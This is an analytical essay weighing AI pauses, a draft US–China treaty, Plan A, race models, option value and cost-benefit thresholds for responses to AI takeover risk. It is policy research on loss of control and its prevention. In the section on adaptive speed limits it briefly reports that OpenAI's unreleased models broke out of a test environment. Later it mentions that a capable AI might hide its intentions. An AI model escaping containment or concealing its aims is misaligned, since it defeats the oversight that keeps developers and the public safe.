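A country that slows down alone can do so safely for about as long as its lead lasts. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by using American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of about six months. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded.

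If Chinese progress depends that heavily on American progress, an American rule also slows some developers it doesn't legally bind. The AI Futures Project also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so China might get each new capability almost immediately if they race ahead. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI surpasses people.

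Eli Lifland has estimated how much risk different uses of the lead would remove. He co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's median estimates, which assume that each plan starts in early 2029. "Takeoff" here means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over.

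| Plan | Takeoff | Risk of AI takeover | Share of the race's risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | – |
| Leading company spends its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% |
| American regulation alone | 1.5 years | 55% | 27% |
| Verified international deal | 6 years | 28% | 63% |

On these figures, the half-year the United States could add alone lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and the further four and a half years under a deal lower it by another 27. An American slowdown is therefore worth much more than its short duration suggests. However, Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and the plans differ in more than speed. In 2025, Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the scenario, put the takeover risk under a similar international plan at 7 percent, a quarter of Lifland's figure.

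The United States' lead is too short to cover a long pause. If it stopped for five years and China didn't, Chinese developers would be ahead for about four of those years. A deal between only those two countries would eventually run into the same problem. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years.

### Models of a race

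In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show why a shrinking lead is dangerous. Each team in their model has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team wins, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 minus the winner's care.

Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and each thinks that a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. The leader then chooses a level of care equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking less care, and would do so because it prefers even a small chance of a safe victory to losing. A restriction that cut the lead by a third, to 0.2, without forcing the leader to be more careful, would raise the risk to 80 percent.

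Hostility between the teams matters as much as the size of the lead. If each team instead sees a rival's safe victory as halfway between winning and catastrophe, the second team is less willing to gamble, so the leader can double its care to 0.6. The risk then falls from 70 to 40 percent.

The race can also become more dangerous when more teams join or when teams know more about each other's skill. The second effect complicates the case for reporting rules. Published figures on compute could help governments agree to slow down, but without an agreement, a company might learn from them that its rival is close enough to beat.

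In this model, a catastrophe is the worst outcome for a team, but it is no worse than a hated rival's victory. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues that this is wrong for superintelligence. A nuclear weapon mainly endangers the enemy, but an AI system that escapes control also threatens the country that built it. If losing control would be much worse than losing the race, a moratorium can serve a country's own interests.

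The essay doesn't work through the hardest case, in which one country halts while its rival carries on. Suppose a country scores +1 if it wins safely, −1 if its rival wins safely, and −c if anyone loses control of superintelligence. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and the winner has a 50 percent chance of losing control. The two safe outcomes cancel out, so racing is worth −0.5c. If the country halts, its rival wins but no longer has to hurry, so the chance of losing control falls to 30 percent. Halting is then worth −0.7 − 0.3c, which beats racing if c is above 3.5.

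A selfish country should therefore halt alone if losing control would be more than 3.5 times as bad as losing the race. This holds only if the rival becomes more careful. If the risk stayed at 50 percent, halting alone would never be in the country's interest, however bad a loss of control would be, because it would give up its chance of winning without becoming any safer.

It is hard to know whether China would slow down. A commenter on the essay says the race is mostly an American idea and China cares more about spreading cheap models through its industries. If so, a halt would cause less displacement than American critics fear. KU Leuven's essay acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain by racing, and that a lack of trust could prevent a joint moratorium even if both sides wanted one.

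### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues try to solve the coverage problem with a treaty led by the United States and China that eventually includes nearly every country. It would set these limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Several well-known models from 2025 are slightly above this limit.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
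- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Developers may keep using existing models but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Countries would have 120 days to move into declared facilities every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so small unmonitored clusters would be of little use for a banned training run. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites with cameras and power measurements, and by rerunning selected computing jobs. Other officials would track new chips from the factory onwards.

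The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for five years, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Officials would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing scientists and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

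Some parts of the plan are much easier to verify than others. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site with 100,000 chips, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether a site with 1,000 could be found, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A few scientists working on a new method with ordinary computers would be even harder to detect.

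The agreement's voting rules are another weak point. A country has to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the executive council agrees unanimously to the inspection. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own spies, and could respond to a veto by threatening to leave the agreement.

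To discourage countries from leaving, the agreement requires them to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable their large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. As a last resort, their draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI facilities, including those in countries that never joined. Allowing such attacks might deter cheating, but it could also start a war, and the expected harm from that war should be counted among the agreement's direct costs.

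The other costs they list are lost benefits from more capable AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, losses for industry and investors, and monitoring powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They don't add these up. The halt could last for decades, so the lost benefits would probably be by far the largest of these costs.

The draft has also quickly become outdated. It relies on existing models being too weak to do much AI research. If they were stronger, its supporters would need to control how people use models as well as how they train them. By July 2026, Anthropic was already devoting part of its research compute to AI-driven research.

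### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow AI development for about a decade without freezing it. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal in 2029, halt training while they count their chips, and resume it in 2030 under joint rules. Capabilities then rise until AI matches the top human experts in 2035. Development pauses again at that level while people and AI systems work on alignment. The move to superintelligence starts in 2040.

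Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100s' worth of chips would declare them first, and within a year the count would include anyone with about 2,800. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, says that governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and would move them to data centres that both countries can audit. The project calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 percent, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them.

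Monitoring is cheap, and nearly all of the deal's cost comes from the delay. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. If a $9 billion system were the only cost, and the deal removed 63 percent of the risk as Lifland estimates, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the deal would be about 1 in 140,000.

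| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Stops until superintelligence looks safe, possibly for decades | Slows, with superintelligence in 2040 |
| Research on algorithms | Banned if it advances general-purpose AI | Allowed, but almost all of it made public |
| Monitored chips | All clusters larger than 16 H100s | Nearly all chips, in jointly audited data centres |
| If the deal fails | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Countries destroy data centres built since the deal |

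The last row addresses the compute that accumulates during any long slowdown. If the deal collapsed after several years, developers could race with 10 or even 100 times as much as before. Under Plan A, China would therefore put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the other side could threaten to seize them. The owner would destroy the chips rather than lose them. The idea is ingenious, but both governments would have to place some of their most valuable property within reach of a rival.

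The two designs also differ on secrecy. Plan A makes research public so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that someone might then publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control of the big data centres useless. He would rather restrict what researchers share. Another commenter replies that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research, both governments would learn of such an algorithm, and either could cheat by running it without the other knowing. Secrecy would therefore keep the algorithm from everyone except the two countries that matter most.

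The project says a full stop might be better than Plan A, but it prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown deal to collapse eventually, plausibly within a decade or so, with less alignment research done in the meantime. The history of arms control gives some support to this worry. Astral Codex Ten notes that the main nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A ten-year plan is more likely to finish before its treaty fails, but it leaves less time to solve alignment if the problem turns out to be very hard.

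Reaching a deal may be the hardest part. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better monitoring can't settle this dispute, because it is about who ends up ahead.

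Hamamoto reports that the people who wrote the scenario give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and the range in the interview is 5 to 20 percent. If it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

### Restrictions that wait for others

A country can avoid the costs of acting alone by passing a restriction that takes effect only if its rivals accept the same one. The $6 trillion rule removes 30 percent of the risk with full compliance and 8 percent without it. If there is a 20 percent chance that the rivals join, the conditional version has an expected cost of $1.2 trillion and removes 6 percent of the risk on average. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify it is 1 percent, the same as under full compliance, because the country pays only if its rivals comply and the rule removes the full 30 percent.

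A universal rule might cost more than a national one, since people couldn't switch to foreign models. But even if the cost rose to $10 trillion, the required probability would be 1.7 percent, less than half the 3.75 percent for acting alone.

The drawback of a conditional rule is that it usually has no effect. Someone who thinks the danger is high enough may prefer to act even if the condition isn't met, and how high it must be depends on how rivals would respond.

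- If rivals never join once they know the country will restrict itself anyway, acting regardless removes 8 percent of the risk instead of 6, for an extra $4.8 trillion. The incremental required probability, meaning the probability needed to justify dropping the condition, is 12 percent.
- If a good example raises the chance that they join from 20 to 40 percent, acting regardless removes 16.8 percent of the risk on average. The incremental required probability is then only 2.2 percent.

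The AI Futures Project has moved towards the second view. Its scenario begins with an international deal, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If the invitation failed and China sped up, the government could limit the damage by loosening its rules again.

The condition needs careful drafting. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still haven't. An AI treaty that waited for every country with a data centre could easily stall in the same way, while one that waited only for the United States and China could start much sooner and pressure the rest to follow. None of the 15 articles in MIRI's draft specifies how many countries must join before its limits apply.

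A 20 percent chance of agreement is at the top of the ranges in Plan A and may be optimistic. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with 26 other countries. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and promised to work together on the risks, but they accepted no limits on training and no inspections. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven considers the declaration one sign that governments are taking the danger more seriously.

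The declaration shows that the two rivals will sign the same document about AI when they give up almost nothing by signing. It is weak evidence about whether they would accept a conditional restriction, because no signatory had to accept a burdensome limit in return for the same limit on a rival. Plan A and MIRI's draft would both require that exchange, and would also require the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

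## Adjusting for time limits and reversibility

Even if every developer obeys a pause, it may lapse before anyone has learned anything, or turn into a ban that lawmakers didn't intend. Either possibility changes how likely a catastrophe has to be to justify the pause. When Bostrom calculates optimal delays, he assumes that whoever stops AI development will restart it on the best date.

### What waiting is worth

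In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why people should be slow to make decisions they can't take back. Environmental economists apply the idea to wild land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farms. If it waits, it will learn whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic information. Clearing the forest is worth 140 either way, but keeping it is worth 320 if it contains something valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting lets the government choose the better option once it knows, whereas clearing the forest now would rule out keeping it.

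Option value is what people gain by keeping a decision open until they know more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calculates it by comparing two cases in which people wait. In one, they learn the facts and then choose. In the other, they settle on whatever looks best on average and never revisit it. Option value is how much better the first case turns out on average, and it doesn't depend on people disliking risk. It can't be negative, because people who learn the facts can still stick to their original plan, but it is zero if they learn nothing that would change their choice.

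### A pause that ends in a test

Suppose safe AI is worth 100, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and a permanent ban is worth nothing either way. A temporary pause costs 5 and ends in a test that always shows correctly whether the AI is safe. If p is the probability that launching the AI would cause a catastrophe, the three choices have these average values:

- Launching now is worth 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p.
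- A permanent ban is worth 0.
- Pausing, then launching only if the AI passes, is worth 100(1 − p) − 5, or 95 − 100p.

The ban beats launching when p is above 100/1,100, or 9.1 percent. The pause beats launching when p is above 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent. The pause also beats the ban unless p is above 95 percent.

At a 5 percent risk, launching is worth 45 and pausing is worth 90. The option value of pausing is 50, ten times its cost. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should therefore oppose a ban and support a pause.

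All of this advantage comes from the test. If the test reveals nothing, people face the same choice after the pause as before it, at a cost of 5. If the test catches half of dangerous systems, the required probability is 1 percent, and if it catches a tenth, it is 5 percent. If it catches fewer than 5.5 percent of dangerous systems, a pause isn't justified at any level of risk, because as the risk rises, a ban becomes the better choice before the pause does.

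The pause might also become permanent. If the chance of that is 30 percent, the pause is worth 0.7 × 100(1 − p) − 5, and the required probability rises to 35/1,030, or about 3.4 percent. The required probability is 1.5 percent if the chance of permanence is 10 percent, and 5.2 percent if it is 50 percent. In this example, the risk of permanence affects the required probability far more than the planned cost of the pause does.

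A pause that might become permanent is partly irreversible too, so it can destroy options as well as preserve them. The economist Robert Pindyck describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which favours acting early, but nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions, which favours waiting. He considers the net effect ambiguous. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, the cheapest such option may be the ability to pause. A government that pays to track chips without halting anyone's AI development forgoes very little and can still pause later, provided it has enough warning to act.

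### Three models of adopting a risky technology

In the example, knowledge arrives because people wait. Economists disagree about whether it would, and that largely determines whether they recommend going slowly.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people become more confident in a new technology with each year that passes without a disaster. In its model, the new technology improves faster than the old one, and each sector of the economy can switch to it. There is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year, and when it does, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. The probability of an eventual disaster falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years without one, and to 3.3 percent after 40.

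The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in the rest as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. The better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its abilities, and because its distant benefits are so large that a few years' delay hardly matters. When damages are small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

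These dates depend heavily on how productive the new technology is at the start. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, it is no better than the old one in the first year, so under their formula nobody uses it for about 18 years in the slower-growth case. If it started out 22 percent more productive, adoption would begin within two years but would still take about 35 years to finish.

The model also suits some dangers better than others. Restricting AI to a tenth of the economy limits the damage from disinformation or faulty software. It does much less to prevent loss of control, since a single company could lose control of a model that no other sector uses.

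In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) assumes the opposite, that people discover harms by using AI and are more likely to discover them the more widely they use it. He calls the kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman assume "lab learning" because it happens without anyone adopting the technology.

Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings benefits of 1, and that if it is harmful it also does damage of 10. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, and lab research has a 50 percent chance of detecting a real harm. Gans's model then gives the highest probability of harm at which society should fully adopt AI immediately.

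| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 10% | 10% |
| In the lab | 10% | 7.1% |
| By using AI | 17.4% | 5.5% |

(A sign error in Gans's January 2024 draft would change the 17.4 percent to about 21 percent.) When people can reverse adoption, AI is worth using even at a short-term loss, because they quickly learn whether it is harmful and stop if it is. When they can't, it is often best to start with partial adoption. At a 10 percent probability of harm, society should adopt AI halfway, and above about 12 percent, not at all.

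Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for speed applies to a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people only if smaller failures reveal the danger first. But he does identify the weakest point in many calls for a pause. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which summarises his work, explains that the case for a pause depends on being able to learn about the harms during the pause.

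*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It assumes that nobody can undo an increase in the technology's scale, and that a company knows at least as much as its regulator but is more willing to gamble, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what else the company might learn. It could tax the company, fix a permanent maximum scale or use a more complicated scheme.

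They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best result in the worst case. Using only its own information, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go faster. It raises the limit faster or slower as evidence arrives. The company may always go more slowly, and if it does, it has probably learned something worrying. Evidence that persuades a risk-taking company to slow down should also persuade everyone else. The regulator never has a reason to replace the limit with a different rule later, so the policy doesn't rely on a promise that a future government might break. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about hard quotas that tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs.

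This is a strong argument for adjustable limits over an all-or-nothing ban, but it leaves open what speed is safe and how to enforce the limit. It also covers only one company, so a rival the regulator can't control could undo the benefit.

The best-known call for a pause was a 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think it came too early. They write that, in hindsight, more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. That is fair evidence for learning by doing, but a gamble with a 95 percent chance of going well will usually look wise afterwards, whether or not it was. Koh and Sanguanmoo were also writing in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's unreleased models broke out of a test environment.

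The models conflict less if a pause stops companies from training stronger AI systems but lets people keep using existing ones. Society then keeps learning by doing from systems whose failures it can probably survive, while delaying a step it may not be able to reverse. How much it learns about stronger systems depends on whether they would fail in the same ways as today's.

### Whether temporary measures end

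The most encouraging precedent is the pause in genetic engineering in the 1970s. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to *Trust in Science*, the letter covered experiments that combined self-copying DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, or with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists universally observed the pause, although many had protested.

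About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict guidelines, according to an account quoted by History of Information. The full moratorium had lasted seven months.

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research covered a narrow set of experiments but applied to the whole field, and it came with a meeting to answer a specific question. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Berg's own group adopted a voluntary moratorium in 1971, which rapid breakthroughs soon overtook. An AI pause would put far more money at stake than either moratorium did.

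A more recent pause lasted longer. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding them in December 2017, after the health department set up a process for reviewing proposals. In May 2025 an executive order paused dangerous gain-of-function research again.

Other temporary measures have become lasting bans. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its seven oldest nuclear reactors for what the government said would be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Since late 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in annual spending laws to stop regulators from considering trials that would edit the heritable DNA of human embryos. The clause expires every year, but Congress has kept renewing it.

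Officials or scientists could lift the pauses on genetic engineering and gain-of-function research once they had agreed on safety procedures. Better procedures did less to answer objections to nuclear power in Germany and to embryo editing, because many opponents distrusted the whole technology or thought its use was wrong. People object to AI both over safety procedures and on these broader grounds, so the example's 30 percent chance that a pause becomes permanent is plausible, but four cases are far too few to establish a rate.

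A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, is the usual protection against this. Its record is mixed. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were set to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, then extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 originally had to be renewed after six months, and Parliament kept versions of it in force until permanent legislation replaced it in 2000. By contrast, the American ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired on schedule in 2004, after ten years.

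These are famous examples rather than a random sample, so they don't show how often lawmakers renew expiring laws. They do suggest that renewal depends partly on who wants the law to end. Security agencies wanted to keep their surveillance powers, while gun owners and manufacturers campaigned against the weapons ban. Some of the world's richest companies would want an AI pause to end, so it is more likely to end early or on schedule than the surveillance examples imply.

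### Compute overhang

The compute overhang, or stock of unused chips, could be large after a long pause. If the compute available for training keeps doubling every six months, developers will have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. If researchers also keep finding methods that cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, the first models after the pause could be as capable as models trained using pre-pause methods and 144 times as much compute as before.

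The build-up might be smaller, since companies that can't train new models have less reason to buy chips. But they would still buy some to serve customers, and they could switch many of those chips to training when the pause ended.

The danger is that developers skip the intermediate models people would have learned from. After such a leap, an imperfect test might miss a dangerous model that a perfect test would catch. Suppose the test catches half of dangerous systems. Without an overhang, the required probability is then 1 percent. It rises to 2.5 percent if the overhang makes a dangerous system one and a half times as likely. If the overhang doubles the likelihood, pausing is never the best choice, because as many dangerous systems get through as without a pause.

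Nuclear testing offers a partial parallel. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. Weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium, which contributed to the rush, as did tension between the two countries.

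Extra compute doesn't have to cause a sudden jump. In Gan's model, the lab resumes at its old pace and spends the surplus on safety research. A government could require something similar by replacing the pause with a speed limit instead of lifting every restriction at once. A speed limit would forgo more benefits, but it would also make the pause easier to end, since officials will be reluctant to end it if they expect a sudden jump.

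### Three ways to end a pause

The law can end a pause on a fixed date, let the legislature vote on renewing it, or keep it in force until AI passes a stated test. The choice among these matters most when the test isn't ready on time.

In the example, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the perfect test is ready when the pause is due to end. If it isn't, a fixed expiry lets developers launch untested AI, while a pause that ends only once AI passes the test becomes permanent. If legislators vote on whether to end the pause, suppose they are equally likely to end it or extend it forever.

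| Choice | Required probability | Value at 5% risk | Value at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | – | 45 | −120 |
| Pause with fixed expiry | 0.8% | 70 | −5 |
| Pause with renewal by vote | 3.0% | 61 | 19 |
| Pause until AI passes the test | 4.3% | 52 | 43 |
| Permanent ban | 9.1% | 0 | 0 |

Fixed expiry has the lowest required probability, but it is the best of the three designs only when the risk is below 9.1 percent, where launching untested AI is better than never launching. Above that level, the best design is a pause that lasts until AI passes the test. At a 20 percent risk, fixed expiry is slightly worse than a permanent ban, because it lets developers launch untested AI whenever the test is late.

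Renewal by vote looks mediocre in the table because the vote is modeled as a coin toss. If legislators instead ended the pause only when the remaining risk was below 9.1 percent, renewal by vote would match the better of the other two designs at every level of risk. But legislators might do worse than a coin toss if companies lobbied hard or a recent accident frightened voters.

The case for a pause tied to a test also depends on what the law counts as passing. If the test wrongly fails one safe system in ten, the required probability for the original pause rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. A test that requires proof of safety could fail every system, because nobody knows how to prove that a very capable AI isn't hiding its intentions. If the test is too easy, the pause ends without making anyone safer.

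California passed a law of this kind in 1976. It bans new nuclear power plants until the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently, and it was still blocking new plants in 2025. Wisconsin adopted a similar law in 1983 but repealed it in 2016, although the country still had no permanent repository. A legislature can drop a test that nobody has passed, so in practice this design also ends in a vote, but here the pause continues if legislators do nothing.

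## Comparing the responses on common numbers

A pause can be worth its cost and still be the wrong choice if a cheaper response would achieve nearly as much. To compare the responses, a government has to apply the break-even formula to each one with the same loss, period and definition of catastrophe.

If a catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the loss at $10 million a life would be $3,400 trillion. The costs and efficacies in this table are invented. The probabilities are for a catastrophe before 2100, the date that many surveys use.

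| Response | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | $100 million | 0.1% | 0.003% (1 in 34,000) |
| Safety research | $100 billion | 1% | 0.3% (1 in 340) |
| Licensing | $1 trillion | 5% | 0.6% (1 in 170) |
| One-year pause | $6 trillion | 10% | 1.8% (1 in 57) |

Changing the size of the loss multiplies every required probability by the same factor, so their order stays the same. With the $2,000 trillion loss from the earlier examples, all four would be 1.7 times higher.

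### Licensing or a pause

Suppose a senator puts the risk at 2 percent. At that estimate, licensing averts an expected loss of $3.4 trillion and costs $1 trillion, for a net gain of $2.4 trillion. The pause averts $6.8 trillion but costs $6 trillion, for a net gain of $0.8 trillion. She might still vote for the pause because her estimate is above its 1.8 percent threshold, but passing that threshold only means the pause is better than doing nothing.

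Judging each response against doing nothing is probably the most common error in these comparisons. If the senator can have only one of the two, she should ask what the pause adds to what licensing would achieve. It costs $5 trillion more and removes another 5 percent of the risk, so

incremental required probability = $5 trillion / (5% × $3,400 trillion) = 2.9%

Anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe between 1.8 and 2.9 percent should choose licensing, even though the pause passes a cost-benefit test. Moving from reporting to research requires a probability of at least 0.33 percent, and moving from research to licensing requires at least 0.66 percent.

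The next table gives the net gain from each response at different levels of risk.

| Risk | Reporting | Research | Licensing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3 billion | −$66 billion | −$830 billion | −$5.7 trillion |
| 0.5% | $17 billion | $70 billion | −$150 billion | −$4.3 trillion |
| 1% | $34 billion | $240 billion | $700 billion | −$2.6 trillion |
| 2% | $68 billion | $580 billion | $2.4 trillion | $0.8 trillion |
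| 10% | $340 billion | $3.3 trillion | $16 trillion | $28 trillion |

Reporting has the lowest required probability, but it is the best single choice only in the top row. Picking the response with the lowest required probability means picking the one with the highest ratio of benefits to costs. At a 10 percent risk, reporting returns $3,400 for every dollar and the pause returns less than $6, but the pause does far more good. *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of draft American guidance on regulatory analysis, warns against using such ratios to indicate net benefits and recommends presenting total and incremental net benefits for rules of different strictness.

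### When the order changes

The order of the four responses depends heavily on how much of the risk each one removes. If research removed less than 0.5 percent of the risk, it would take a higher probability of catastrophe to justify research than to justify licensing. If research removed less than about 0.17 percent, it would also take a higher probability to justify research than to justify the pause.

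If the pause removed 40 percent of the risk instead of 10, its required probability would fall to 0.44 percent, below the 0.6 percent for licensing. Licensing would then never be the best single choice, because research or reporting would be better at risks below about 0.44 percent and the pause would be better at higher risks. Health economists call this extended dominance.

A response can also cost more than another and reduce the risk less. Suppose the pause again removes 10 percent of the risk, but the licensing office is so understaffed that licensing removes only 0.8 percent. Research now costs less than licensing and removes more of the risk, so it dominates licensing, meaning that it is the better choice at any estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could still truthfully say that licensing is worth its cost, because its required probability is 3.7 percent when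 compared with doing nothing.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1165-2-502* (1999) applies the same reasoning to plans for restoring ecosystems. Planners first check that no other plan could produce the same restoration more cheaply, then calculate what each further increase in restoration would cost. The order matters because comparing the pause with the dominated licence gives an incremental required probability of 1.6 percent, while the correct comparison, with research, gives 1.9 percent.

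### Combining responses

Dominance rules out a response only when a government has to choose just one. The weak licence could still be worth adopting alongside research for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent.

When responses work independently, each removes a fixed share of the risk the others leave. Together, the four responses in the first table would leave 84.6 percent of the risk (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.9). They would remove 15.4 percent, slightly less than the 16.1 percent their efficacies add up to. Adding the pause to the other three requires a probability of 1.9 percent instead of 1.8. Shulman and Thornley combine separate dangers in the same way, so risks of 10, 3 and 5 percent make 17 percent instead of 18.

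The difference is much larger for very effective responses. Two responses that each remove 60 percent of the risk together remove 84 percent. The second adds only 24 percentage points, so the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it is two and a half times as high as it would be if it were the only response.

Responses can also overlap. Suppose 3 of the 5 percentage points of risk that licensing removes come from models that a pause would have stopped. The two together then remove 12 percent of the risk. Adding licensing to a pause requires a probability of catastrophe of at least 1.5 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for licensing alone. The threshold for adding a pause to licensing is 2.5 percent.

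Other responses reinforce each other. Safety research might achieve more during a pause, because researchers would have time to use what they learned before stronger models arrived. Suppose research and a pause together remove 15 percent of the risk instead of 11. Adding research to the pause then gains 5 points, and the probability needed to justify it falls from 0.3 to 0.06 percent. Adding the pause to research gains 14 points and requires a probability of 1.3 percent. Supporters of each policy can fairly claim the extra 4 points when theirs is the one being added, but summing the two gains counts those points twice and gives 19 instead of 15.

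### When estimates of the risk disagree

Checking whether a disagreement about the risk would change the decision is useful before trying to settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Both groups should still support the reporting rules, since a 0.003 percent chance is enough to justify them.

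Both groups should also reject a pause that still costs $6 trillion but binds so few developers that it removes only 0.2 percent of the risk. Under the full break-even formula, that pause is justified only if the probability of catastrophe is at least 47 percent. The required probabilities for research, licensing and the original pause lie between the two groups' estimates, so the group with the higher estimate should accept these responses and the group with the lower estimate should reject them.

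A few estimates of the risk are too low to justify even the reporting rules. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle 90 percent of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. But someone whose best guess is one in a million should still support the rules if she thinks there is a 1 in 30 chance that the risk is really 0.1 percent, because that possibility alone raises her average estimate to about 0.0033 percent.

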